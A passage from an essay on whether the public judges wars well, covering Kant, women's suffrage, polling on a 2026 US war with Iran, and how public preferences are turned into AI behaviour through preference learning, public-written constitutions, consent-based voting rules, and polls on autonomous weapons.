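The vote also counts against the idea that people will avoid wars they have to fight themselves. Many of the citizens who voted for the expedition expected to sail with it, and according to Thucydides the ordinary soldiers looked forward to the pay.

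An AI that consulted citizens could create the same pressure as a show of hands if it kept a record of each person's answers. People would have to trust everyone who might ever read the record, including future governments.

### What happened when women got the vote

Baum objected to letting the public decide who counts because the existing electorate has to make the decision. Over the past century or so, electorates in many countries made such a decision when they gave women the vote, and researchers have studied whether women's suffrage affected war. The article *The Suffragist peace* combines survey experiments with records of conflicts between countries. It finds that, across a variety of settings, women are on average less willing than men to support threats or start conflicts. Joslyn Barnhart and Robert Trager develop the argument in a book of the same name and conclude that democracies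 in which women can vote are less likely to go to war. The historian Mona Siegel (2023), in *The peaceful case for giving women the vote*, finds their case persuasive but not perfect.

The difference between men and women doesn't have to be large to change a decision. If 54% of men and 44% of women support a war, an electorate of men approves it, but an electorate with equal numbers of men and women rejects it, with 49% in favour. The same ten-point difference has no effect if 65% of men and 55% of women are in favour. So women's suffrage should matter most when opinion is closely divided, or when leaders expect it to be and avoid a war for that reason.

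It is hard to show from historical records that women's votes caused the peace. Many countries gave women the vote around the time of the two world wars, when alliances, trade and weapons were also changing. Countries that did so early may also have been more peaceful for other reasons. Random assignment, as in the Vietnam draft lottery, would solve this problem, but no country has assigned women's suffrage at random.

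Women are also not always more peaceful than men. In Sagan and Valentino's experiment, they were as willing as men to approve a nuclear strike on Iran, and in some scenarios more willing. Sagan suggests that women usually oppose war because they are more protective of the people they love, and that the same instinct leads them to favour the bomb when the alternative is the death of American soldiers. The study doesn't test this explanation directly. But if it is right, adding women to the electorate would make some wars less likely without better protecting civilians on the other side.

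Some leaders of the campaign for women's votes supported their countries' wars. When the First World War began, Marguerite de Witt Schlumberger, the president of the French Union for Women's Suffrage, told its members to put their campaign aside. In the United States, Carrie Chapman Catt had helped to found a women's peace organisation, but in 1917 committed the country's main suffrage association to the war effort. According to SHGAPE, a society of historians of the period, Catt did this to avoid endangering the campaign for the vote. The peace organisation's New York branch expelled her. If other women supported the war for the same reason, their public support in 1917 is weak evidence of how they would have voted on it.

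## When has the public judged wars well?

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that wars would become rarer if citizens had to agree to them. The essay remains the best-known case for giving the public a say over war. Its argument depends more on citizens having to suffer the consequences of their mistakes than on their being wise.

### The people who pay for a war

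Kant argues that republics will start fewer wars because their governments need the citizens' consent. The citizens would have to do the fighting, pay for the war out of their own property, repair the damage and live with the debt, so he expects them to hesitate before agreeing. But a ruler who treats the country as his property can go to war without giving up his banquets, hunts or palaces. He can start a war for a trivial reason and leave his diplomats to justify it.

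Modern wars often skip one of these steps. Congress never authorised the 2026 attack on Iran, and volunteer soldiers and borrowed money spare most voters the burdens that were supposed to make them hesitate. The Athenian vote to attack Sicily more directly challenges the idea that such burdens make voters hesitate, since many who voted for the attack expected to go.

Kant would not have counted Athens as a republic. He thought a republic must have representatives and must separate the people who make the laws from those who carry them out, and he regarded direct democracy as a form of despotism. He therefore offers little support to anyone who wants a government, or an AI, to do whatever the majority asks. His argument supports giving the public a veto over war, because he trusts the reluctance of people who would have to fight and pay for it, but it doesn't justify starting a war just because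 most people want one.

### Steady opinions and sensible distinctions

A veto is of little use if the people who hold it keep changing their minds. In *The Rational Public* (1992), the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro collected more than 1,000 policy questions that pollsters had put to Americans at least twice in the same words between 1935 and 1990. Opinion showed no statistically significant change on 58% of them. When opinion did change, Page and Shapiro could usually connect the shift to events or new information. Views on foreign policy moved more abruptly than views on domestic policy, largely because wars and crises happen suddenly.

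Public opinion can be steady and still be wrong, as with the lasting belief that Saddam Hussein was involved in the September 11 attacks. Page and Shapiro accepted that a government can mislead the public even when people reason sensibly from what they hear.

Bruce Jentleson, another political scientist, studied American opinion on the use of force in the 1980s and in the Gulf crisis of 1990–91. *The Pretty Prudent Public* (1992) found that Americans were more willing to use force to restrain an aggressive government than to change who governed a country. Most supported the bombing of Libya in 1986, which was a response to a terrorist attack, but aid to the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government was unpopular. The distinction makes sense, since restraining an aggressor can be a limited task, while a new government may need help for years. Americans did approve of the invasions of Grenada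 and Panama, although each replaced a government. Jentleson thought their quick success explained these exceptions.

Opinion on Iran in 2026 fits this pattern only partly. Ramsay and Gallagher note that in CNN's poll from the first weekend, 44% favoured trying to overthrow the Iranian government, slightly more than approved of the military action. But when YouGov asked a week later who should choose Iran's leader, 76% said the Iranian people and 6% said the US government. Some Americans apparently favoured removing Iran's rulers but did not want the US government to choose their successors.

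People also seem to care what kind of country they would be attacking. Democracies almost never fight one another, a pattern political scientists call the democratic peace. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) tested whether voters might be part of the reason. They asked people in the United States and Britain whether they would support a military strike against an imaginary country that was close to developing nuclear weapons. At random, some people read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. Support was about 13 percentage points lower in Britain and 11 points lower in the United States when the target was a democracy.

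The experiments suggest that people saw a democracy as less threatening and an attack on it as less moral. Expectations of cost or failure did little to explain why people were less willing to attack democracies, which fits poorly with Kant's argument that citizens hesitate because of what a war will cost them. Tomz and Weeks point out that costs alone could not explain the democratic peace, since voters who cared only about costs should keep democracies out of wars in general, whereas in practice democracies mainly avoid fighting each other.

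This result looks less like good judgement if "democracy" just makes people think of a white population. The political scientists Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy proposed that explanation and ran new experiments that varied the imaginary country's racial makeup as well as its government. Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, reanalysed the data and found little support for it. Americans were not significantly more willing to attack a mostly nonwhite country than a mostly white one. Specifying the country's racial makeup reduced the effect of democracy by 19%, a change small enough to be due to chance. In a larger follow-up survey, describing the target as nonwhite weakened the effect, but the change just missed statistical significance. Tomz and Weeks are defending their own finding, but they mostly used tests their critics had proposed.

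*Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* reports a survey experiment in which Chinese citizens showed the same reluctance to attack democracies as people in Western countries. If people have this preference whether or not they can vote, it can't by itself explain why democracies keep the peace with each other. Governments would also have to act on it, so Kant's requirement that citizens consent to war still matters.

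### What Americans expected of the war with Iran

The 2026 war is a harder test than an imaginary country, because people made predictions that later events could prove wrong. Most of the early polls in this table come from Ramsay and Gallagher's review.

| Early judgement | Share who held it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The war will last months or longer | 71% (Quinnipiac, 6–8 March) | A ceasefire after 38 days, new fighting by July, and "effectively over" in Trump's words on 9 November |
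| The war will last more than a month | 80% (YouGov, 6–9 March) | As above |
| Trump has no clear plan for Iran | 60% (CNN, from 28 February) | Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which the administration had not expected |
| Iran was not an imminent military threat | 59% (Quinnipiac, 6–8 March) | Hard to check against events |
| Iran is unlikely to get a new government favourable to the United States | 49%, against 44% who thought it likely (Quinnipiac, 6–8 March) | Iran's government replaced its dead leader with his son |

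The public predicted the war's length better than the president did, though how much better depends on when the war ended. Trump first estimated four to five weeks, which could be called nearly right if the war ended with the ceasefire, after about five and a half weeks. But the United States blockaded Iran's ports within a week of the ceasefire, and the fighting later resumed. If those later events count as part of the war, the 71% who expected it to last months were correct. The 32% in YouGov's poll who expected more than a year look too pessimistic if Trump's November statement holds.

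People also distinguished between a real threat and an immediate one. In a Fox News poll from the first days of the war, 61% agreed that Iran posed a real threat to national security. In YouGov's poll, 25% called the threat immediate, 38% said there was a threat but not an immediate one, and 23% saw no threat. Doubt was reasonable, because the administration said it went to war partly to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, after claiming that its bombing in June 2025 had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Voters could see the tension between these claims without secret intelligence. But we can't tell from the war whether they were right about the threat, because the bombing may have prevented an attack.

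The doubts about planning have better support. Early in the war, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which tankers carry oil out of the Persian Gulf. When YouGov asked in April how much the administration had planned for this, 42% said not at all, 16% said a little and 18% said a lot. Ramsay and Gallagher report that later accounts showed the administration had dismissed the possibility because Iran had never closed the strait before, but that the public couldn't have known this at the time. After the strait closed, respondents probably made a reasonable guess that nobody had prepared for it.

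Ramsay and Gallagher overstate the public's doubts about diplomacy when they write in their summary that a majority thought the United States had not exhausted the diplomatic path before attacking. In the CNN poll behind the claim, 39% said the country had not made enough effort, 27% said it had and 33% were not sure. The claim of a majority holds only if the unsure are counted as critics.

### Right answers and dislike of the president

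Trump was already unpopular, so many people may have given the right answers because they disliked him. CNN's first poll offers some support for this objection. In it, 59% had little or no trust in his decisions about using force in Iran, and almost the same shares disapproved of the attack and saw no clear plan. These could largely be the same people expressing one opinion in three ways. Later in March, AP-NORC asked how far people trusted Trump on nuclear weapons, military force abroad and relations with adversaries, and the results differed by only a percentage point or two. Ramsay and Gallagher conclude that respondents were giving their general opinion of him.

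Dislike of Trump doesn't explain all the answers. The opening attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and more than 40 other leaders. In Quinnipiac's poll, 48% called the killings justified and 43% did not, so some people who opposed the war must have thought the killings were justified. Most Republicans supported the war, but most also told YouGov it would last more than a month. By late May, 33% of Republicans thought the war had done American interests more harm than good, and 25% thought the opposite, according to Brookings' *Most Americans say the Iran war is bad for America* (2026).

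Distrust can also be a sensible way to judge a claim. A voter who has heard a president exaggerate the success of one bombing campaign has grounds for discounting what he says about the next. But a voter who disbelieves a president on principle will also disbelieve him when he is telling the truth. Many Americans trusted Bush in 2003 and were misled about Iraq, while many distrusted Trump in 2026 and came closer to the truth about Iran. If trust in the president explains both results, the public's accuracy depended heavily on whether the president deserved the trust he had, which polls do not measure.

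The opposition also failed to prevent the war. Brookings describes a poll, taken between 5 and 9 February, in which 21% of Americans favoured attacking Iran and 30% thought a war would serve American interests. Nearly a third had no view on an attack, so not everyone outside the 21% opposed it, but the poll clearly did not show public consent. The attack came less than three weeks later. Under Kant's scheme, the president would first have had to win over the doubters or their representatives.

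Unpopularity may have limited the war once it had started. Brookings suggests this was one reason the administration seemed to prefer prolonging a shaky truce in the spring, and Trump's November statement came within days of the midterm elections. The timing suggests that public opinion influenced him, but a costly stalemate gave him other reasons to stop.

### Would experts do better?

Scholars of the Middle East judged at least one aspect of the Iran war better than the public did: what kind of government it would produce. In a survey of academic specialists reported by Brookings, taken before and just after the war began, 5% supported launching it and 1% thought it would produce a pro-American democracy in Iran. After a week of fighting, 44% of the public thought a friendly government was likely. The questions differed, since a government can be friendly without being democratic, but that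 is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The president and his advisers, not these scholars, made the decision. They had intelligence briefings that neither the scholars nor the public could see, but they failed to anticipate the closure of the strait. Leaving the decision to experts could mean relying on either group, and in February 2026 the two would have given opposite advice.

Evidence from beyond a single war suggests that leaders and ordinary people often think alike. In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer gathered paired experiments, in which researchers made the same random change to a question for political elites, such as politicians, officials or officers, and for ordinary people. If leaders reason differently, the change should affect them differently. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) report in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua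 Kertzer* that the two groups' reactions differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons, or 12%. Kertzer also found that much of the gap between leaders' and the public's opinions on foreign policy disappeared after he adjusted for demographic differences.

Guntermann and Lenz checked Kertzer's result and found that only 28 of the changes clearly affected the public and only 30 clearly affected the elites. If neither group responds to a change, they look alike in Kertzer's total, even if they think differently. The elites reacted differently from the public to 43% of the changes that clearly affected the public, and the public reacted differently from the elites to 63% of those that clearly affected the elites. Those percentages are probably too high, because selecting changes with a clear effect on one group favours cases where chance exaggerated that effect. The experiments therefore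 give little reason to think that leaders reason much better about war than the public, but they don't show that the two groups reason in the same way.

Leaders have a clearer weakness in knowing what the public wants. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) uses seven pairs of surveys from between 2004 and 2024, covering 4,852 foreign policy leaders and 13,687 American adults. The leaders, who included officials, members of Congress, academics and journalists, estimated what share of Americans held various views, such as that the United States should send weapons to Ukraine. The researchers compared these estimates with what Americans told pollsters.

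The leaders' estimates were close on only one of the 24 questions, the one about using force to protect the oil supply. Across all the questions, the correlation between real and estimated support was 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. In similar studies of domestic policy, the correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.97. On average, 80% of the leaders underestimated support for policies that involved the country more in the world, and 93% overestimated support for withdrawing from it. Even leaders who favoured an active foreign policy thought the public was more isolationist than it was.

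A 2018 experiment showed the same mistake in a decision about war. Kertzer and colleagues described an African country that had invaded a weaker neighbour and was killing civilians, and asked people whether the United States should send its military to push the invaders out. Some read that NATO supported intervening and others that NATO opposed it. NATO's support raised public approval by 19 points, but leaders guessed it would add only four. Leaders underestimated public approval by 28 points when NATO opposed intervening and by 43 points when NATO supported it. Ordinary people made smaller errors than leaders when estimating what other Americans thought.

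Such mistakes can affect decisions. Kertzer and colleagues cite research arguing that the Clinton administration withdrew from Somalia in 1993, after American soldiers died in the Black Hawk Down battle, because officials assumed the public would turn against the mission. Polls from the time showed that Americans were far more willing to continue than the White House thought. Leaving may have been the right choice, but a leader who claims to know what citizens want without asking them will often be wrong. The evidence also gives reason to doubt that the public naturally restrains leaders from war, since in these cases people were more willing to intervene than their leaders thought.

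Leaders also have their own interests. In five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, Curtis Bram found that all three groups were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. Politicians in closely fought districts were among the most willing. The experiments were not about war, but they give reason to doubt that officials will protect democratic rules that voters would give up.

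A bad record for polls is therefore not enough to justify handing decisions about war to experts. Anyone proposing that would have to name the experts and compare forecasts that they and the public made on the same questions before the outcome was known. On Iraq's weapons in 2003, the government was as wrong as the citizens it informed, even though it had its own intelligence agencies. On Iran, there is a good case that the scholars judged better than both the public and the president, but no rule required the president to listen to them either.

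## How are citizens' preferences turned into the behaviour of AI systems?

A president can ignore a poll, but a developer can train an AI system on people's answers so that those answers affect what it tells users. The usual method, *preference learning*, trains an AI on people's choices between possible responses. Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies behind Claude and ChatGPT, have also used public input to write the principles an AI should follow. More recently, researchers have proposed rules that would let groups of citizens block an option.

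### Learning from comparisons

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe how preference learning works. Developers put together a large set of prompts, meaning questions or requests that a user might type, and have a model produce at least two answers to each. A hired judge, called an annotator, picks the better of two answers. The developers then use these choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives any answer a numerical score. Most use the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the gap between two scores into the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other:

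Chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the score of A minus the score of B

The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A is one point ahead, and 88% when A is two points ahead. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible under the formula. Because the reward model works from the text of an answer, it can also score answers that nobody has judged.

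Finally, the AI answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far training moves the AI from its earlier behaviour. If developers set the penalty low, a small difference between two scores can strongly affect which answer the AI gives.

The formula treats a 60–40 split among annotators the same way whatever caused it, but it makes most sense when annotators agree on what a good answer is and differ only because they sometimes make mistakes. If 60% prefer one explanation of photosynthesis, some of the other 40% may have read carelessly. But if 60% prefer an answer that recommends bombing Iran, the other 40% probably haven't made a mistake.

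### How disagreement becomes a single ranking

Suppose 100 people compare three ways of dealing with a hostile government. Sixty rank strikes first, sanctions second and talks third. The other 40 rank sanctions first, talks second and strikes third. Strikes beat sanctions by 60 to 40, and beat talks by the same margin. But sanctions win the Borda count, with its two points for a first place and one for a second:

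| Option | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Sanctions | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Talks | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Halpern and colleagues give a proof that Bradley-Terry scores put answers in the same order as a Borda count. The proof covers an idealised case in which developers know what share of people prefers each answer in every pair, and the reward model can give each answer any score. An option's Borda score depends on the average share of people who prefer it to each of its rivals. That average is 60% for strikes, 70% for sanctions and 20% for talks.

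The best-fitting scores in this example are 0.31 for sanctions, 0 for strikes and −1.24 for talks. They lead to these predictions:

| Comparison | People who really prefer the first option | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes or sanctions | 60% | 42% |
| Strikes or talks | 60% | 78% |
| Sanctions or talks | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, because no set of scores on a single scale can reproduce this pattern of opinion. But each option's average prediction is correct. The predictions for strikes, 42% and 78%, average 60%, the true figure. Raising an option's score raises its predicted share against every rival, so an option with a higher average must also have a higher score. Sanctions have the highest average and therefore the highest score, so the reward model predicts that most people prefer them to strikes, although most people said the opposite.

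Training can turn this narrow lead into near-certainty. Suppose the AI was equally likely to recommend each option before training. With one setting of the penalty, the trained AI would recommend sanctions 51% of the time, strikes 38% and talks 11%. With a penalty a tenth as large, it would recommend sanctions 95% of the time.

Sanctions may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks them last and 40 people rank strikes last. A Borda count favours answers that most people can accept, though critics say this rewards blandness. But a routine step in preparing the data can reverse the result. Halpern and colleagues say many developers first replace a split judgment with the majority's choice. The training data would then show strikes winning both their comparisons outright, and the AI would learn to recommend them.

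The result also depends on which answers people see. Nobody ranked talks first, but if talks had not been on the list, strikes would have won by 60 to 40. Strikes would also win if the list had four slightly different versions of the case for them and people were evenly divided between the versions. Each version would win 54% of its comparisons on average, against 52% for sanctions. Near-duplicates are common because a language model often gives the same answer in different words. Researchers have designed a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide how similar answers must be to count as close.

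In practice, a reward model may not even follow the Borda order. It scores a vast number of answers with one set of internal settings, and the settings that fit best overall can get particular comparisons wrong. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple type of reward model can score one answer above another that every annotator preferred.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. If each person chooses once between strikes and sanctions, an even split could mean that nobody minds much either way, or that both halves of the public feel strongly. Under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these cases apart.

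Developers can also train the AI without scores, so that people would prefer its answers to any rival answer at least half the time. For the 100 people above, it would recommend strikes, which a majority prefers to each alternative. When the majorities form a cycle, as with the 23 voters earlier, it would have to choose partly at random. For those voters, it would recommend sanctions 64% of the time, an air strike 27% and talks 9%. Those odds reflect the voters' disagreement, but few governments would want advice on bombing that could change each time they asked.

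In all these versions, the developers choose the prompts, a model usually writes the answers, and whoever took the annotation job picks between them. The developers then decide how to process those choices and how strongly to train on them.

### Principles written by the public

Written principles are easier for outsiders to inspect than a reward model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology, let members of the public propose such principles. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the country by age, gender, income and region, but screened out people who had never come across generative AI.

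Participants used Polis, a website where people vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's short statements. After voting on 30, they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers had started with 21 statements, seven of them taken from principles Anthropic already used. They removed duplicates, insults, nonsense and anything they judged irrelevant, which left 275 statements. For example, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing.

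The researchers chose among the remaining statements using a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. The measure multiplies the share of one group that agrees with a statement by the share of the other group that agrees. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agree, the result is 0.77, which was enough for inclusion. If everyone in one group but only 60% of the other agrees, the result is 0.60, which was not enough, however large the first group was.

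This protects a smaller group from a larger one, but it gives an AI no guidance on questions that deeply divide the public. The poll that was under way when Trump bombed Iran in June 2025 shows why, if we treat Republicans and Democrats as the two groups. Before the announcement, 34% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats supported bombing, which multiply to 0.054. Afterwards, the figures were 70% and 5%, which multiply to 0.035. Republican support had roughly doubled, yet a principle in favour of bombing would have been further from inclusion. A principle against bombing would have failed too, because only about 17% of Republicans opposed it after the announcement.

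Anthropic's existing principles contained 95 separate ideas, so the researchers kept the 95 ideas from the public that had the highest consensus. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, an AI used these instructions to pick the better of two answers, a job done by annotators in ordinary preference learning.

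Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two lists shared about half their ideas. The public's principles put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

| Test | Model with the public's principles | Model with Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
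| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 | 22 |

The model with the public's principles also showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including age, race and disability. The two models did not differ significantly in helpfulness. Anthropic's version was rated more harmless by a margin that was just statistically significant, although the paper's abstract calls the models equivalent. On the usual reading of these ratings, people would pick Anthropic's version as the more harmless only about 53% of the time. The study did not directly test whether either model followed its principles.

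When Huang and colleagues gave both models questions from opinion polls, the one trained on the public's principles answered slightly less like Americans across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. Participants may have wanted it to decline, given their emphasis on impartiality. People can feel strongly about a war and still not want an AI to repeat their view, so a poll about the war is weak evidence of how they want the AI to behave.

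Participants had more control here than annotators usually do, because they could raise their own questions. But the researchers decided how to merge statements, which ones to remove and how many to keep.

### OpenAI's survey

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people to judge answers, then used their judgments to revise its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The participants lived in 19 countries, with around a third in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. OpenAI chose the prompts, concentrating on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking.

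An AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI concluded that participants largely agreed with its rules. But the figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the rules, and another model might interpret them differently. GPT-5 Thinking had also been trained on human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to people's than the rules alone would have.

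Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. To find possible changes, OpenAI had a researcher read participants' responses and an AI search them for patterns. The researcher noticed that people wanted the model to recognise indirect hints of suicide, a request the AI had missed. OpenAI did not check with the participants that its final proposals matched what they had meant.

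OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consulting firm's summary of the study, describes how OpenAI responded to some of the proposals. OpenAI adopted a clarification that its models may write political content for a broad audience, regardless of the politician or cause. Many participants also favoured allowing political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individual voters on a large scale. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but put off the change until it had better safeguards.

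The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) still barred erotica in most contexts. It did tell models to respond supportively to indirect signs of suicidal feelings, and it included an example of a model criticising a pseudoscientific practice. The study had raised both subjects, though the company may have had other reasons for including them.

OpenAI acknowledged that participants judged each case in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. For example, someone could approve of an erotic story without thinking about children's safety, or like a persuasive political message without considering what would happen if a campaign sent out millions, each tailored to its reader. That is a good reason not to adopt people's choices automatically, but OpenAI designed the exercise this way. It could have asked a follow-up question about the trade-off, as pollsters did in April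 2026 when they asked Americans whether they would accept a deal that let Iran keep its enriched uranium.

The company also made the final decision. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that a group from across the company approves the final text. OpenAI says that public feedback has led to many changes, but it is less willing to let public input alter its most basic rules. The participants were therefore more like people answering a poll, whose views OpenAI could consider but did not have to follow.

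### Reasons and wider samples

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) contains the criteria that people in OpenAI's study used to judge the answers. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (the model should avoid this) to 10 (the model should do this), and they could also write their own. For example, when the prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, one criterion called for arguments on both sides and another for a clear, one-sided position.

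The researchers used these criteria to score new answers and tested the scores on 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking in about 75% of comparisons. That ranking averaged the positions people gave each answer, which amounts to a Borda count. It is easier to predict than an individual's choice because averaging hides much of the disagreement.

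Knowing people's reasons can change how we interpret their choices. An AI that learned only from people's yes or no answers about Bush's ultimatum to Iraq would have missed how many of his supporters were deferring to him. But the CoVal criteria are an incomplete record. When a participant wrote a criterion, only that participant rated it, and a shorter list of the most popular criteria often reflects the group's dominant views. Hitzig and colleagues warn that there is no single correct way to combine the ratings, and that a high score does not prove an answer is good.

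Other researchers have tried to hear from a wider range of people. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied the preferences of 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries, and released 233,319 comparisons for other developers to use. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, based their dataset on the Integrated Values Survey, which uses nationally representative samples, because existing models disproportionately reflect Western values. This work improves on recruiting whoever wants an annotation job. But if developers fit a single set of Bradley-Terry scores to the larger sample, they will still combine people's preferences by something close to a Borda count.

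### Letting groups block an option

In a different approach, generative social choice, a language model writes statements and people's preferences determine which to keep, so people aren't limited to a fixed list of options. The method, developed by Fish and colleagues, aims to find several statements that together represent the public, as Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. It can therefore offer guarantees to minorities without requiring everyone to agree on one text. If the model wrote five statements about Iran, for example, a fifth of the public with a shared position could expect one of the five to reflect it. A government would learn more from those statements than from an approval rating, but would still have to decide what to do if one called for strikes and another for withdrawal.

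Chooi and colleagues try to find one statement that everyone can tolerate by giving each group of voters veto power in proportion to its size. A group with 30% of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. In the example with 100 people, the 40 who rank strikes last can block them, because a group of that size must prefer more than 60% of the options to strikes, and they prefer two of the three, or 67%. The other 60 can block talks in the same way. No group can block sanctions, so sanctions are the only option left.

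The value of a veto depends on who or what writes the alternatives. If a model produced eight plans for air strikes, one for sanctions and one for talks, the same 40 people could block at most the three strike plans they liked least. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters would need to find the source of the alternatives broadly acceptable. They tested their method on preferences that ChatGPT had generated for imaginary people, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works with real people.

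*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a way to decide which options a society consents to, leaving the choice among them to someone else. People rank the options and say which ones they find acceptable. An option can fail because too few people accept it, because it burdens a minority disproportionately, or because a clearly better option exists.

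An option passes the test of support if enough voters find it acceptable, for example at least 60%. The protection for minorities works like Chooi and colleagues' veto, except that people can't help to block an option they have called acceptable. Suppose 10 of the 40 people who rank strikes last would still accept them. The other 30 could veto strikes only if they preferred more than 70% of the options to strikes, but they prefer only 67%. If everyone found sanctions acceptable, though, the test for a clearly better option would still rule out strikes.

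Dong and colleagues also combine these tests, so that a minority's power to block an option depends on how many people accept that option. Each exclusion under their rules can be traced to particular voters or to a better option. The support threshold can also rule out every option. That would be little help to a government under attack, because doing nothing is also a choice.

Collective consent, like Kant's veto over war, limits what a government may do but doesn't require it to do anything. The government would still choose among the permitted options, and whoever ran the process would list the options to be voted on, set the threshold for consent and decide who could vote. If only Americans could vote, the rule would not protect the people of Mashhad.

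## Are opinions about AI as easily moved as opinions about war?

Training comparisons, written principles and vetoes are useful only if people would give roughly the same answers when asked again. On war, Americans' answers often changed with the wording of the question or the president's latest decision. Opinions about AI could be steadier, since most people have used a chatbot but few have seen war firsthand. They could also be easier to change, since the subject is newer and political parties have only started to take sides.

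### Weapons that choose their own targets

Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a person's approval, involve both war and AI. Gallup asked Americans about them in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an organisation concerned with America's technological rivalry with China. In *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, Vigers and Lall report that 39% supported developing such weapons and 48% opposed it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, 53% supported it and 32% opposed it.

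An AI that followed the larger group would have reversed its advice. That doesn't make the poll faulty, because a person can consistently oppose starting an arms race and refuse to lose one. But citizens can't inspect a Chinese weapons laboratory, just as they couldn't inspect an Iraqi one in 2003. They would have to rely on their government to know whether a rival had such weapons, and the government might already want to build its own.

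Many Americans already believe that China is ahead in AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 31% of men and 41% of women thought China was more advanced, while 18% of men and 7% of women thought the United States was. The strongest publicly available models come from American companies, but the belief may still be right about military AI, since a country could lead in chatbots and trail in weapons. Someone who believes China is ahead may answer Gallup's first question as if it were the second.

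People are more consistent about keeping a human in charge. For the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), commissioned by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the polling firm Morning Consult asked 2,200 adults several versions of the question in early March 2026. 75% agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment, and 73% supported requiring a human operator's approval. But when asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, only 57% rejected the idea and 29% accepted it. At least 4% of the sample must have both accepted it and agreed that humans should be involved. The pollsters offered "agree" and "disagree" as answers to a yes-or-no question, which may have confused people. A majority favoured human control in every version, though its size varied by 18 points.

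### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to give the military broader access to Claude or lose a $200 million contract. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that by early March the Pentagon had formally labelled the company a supply chain risk and Anthropic had sued.

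The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, commissioned a Morning Consult poll of 1,976 adults on 25 February and published the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Asked in general terms, 67% said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even if the government disagrees. When the alternative was to give the military full access for national security, 53% said AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses and 29% said they should not.

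Stating the trade-off lowered support for companies' limits by 15 points among Democrats and 22 among Republicans. Some of those people may have been consistent, since a company can have a duty to set limits that the government still has the right to override. But 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute they were judging, and only 12% had heard a lot.

Later polls offered people other choices. Change Research interviewed 1,541 registered voters between 8 and 12 March and named no outside sponsor for its poll.

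| Poll | For the company's limits | For the military or government | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF: may companies restrict uses, or must they give full access? | 53% | 29% | Not stated |
| ARI: what should the government do if a company refuses? | 41% would negotiate limits | 28% would compel the company or ban it from business | 31% unsure |
| Change Research: who should decide how the military uses a company's AI? | 42% | 17% | 23% want a compromise |
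| Change Research: Anthropic or Hegseth? | 47% | 31% | 21% unsure |

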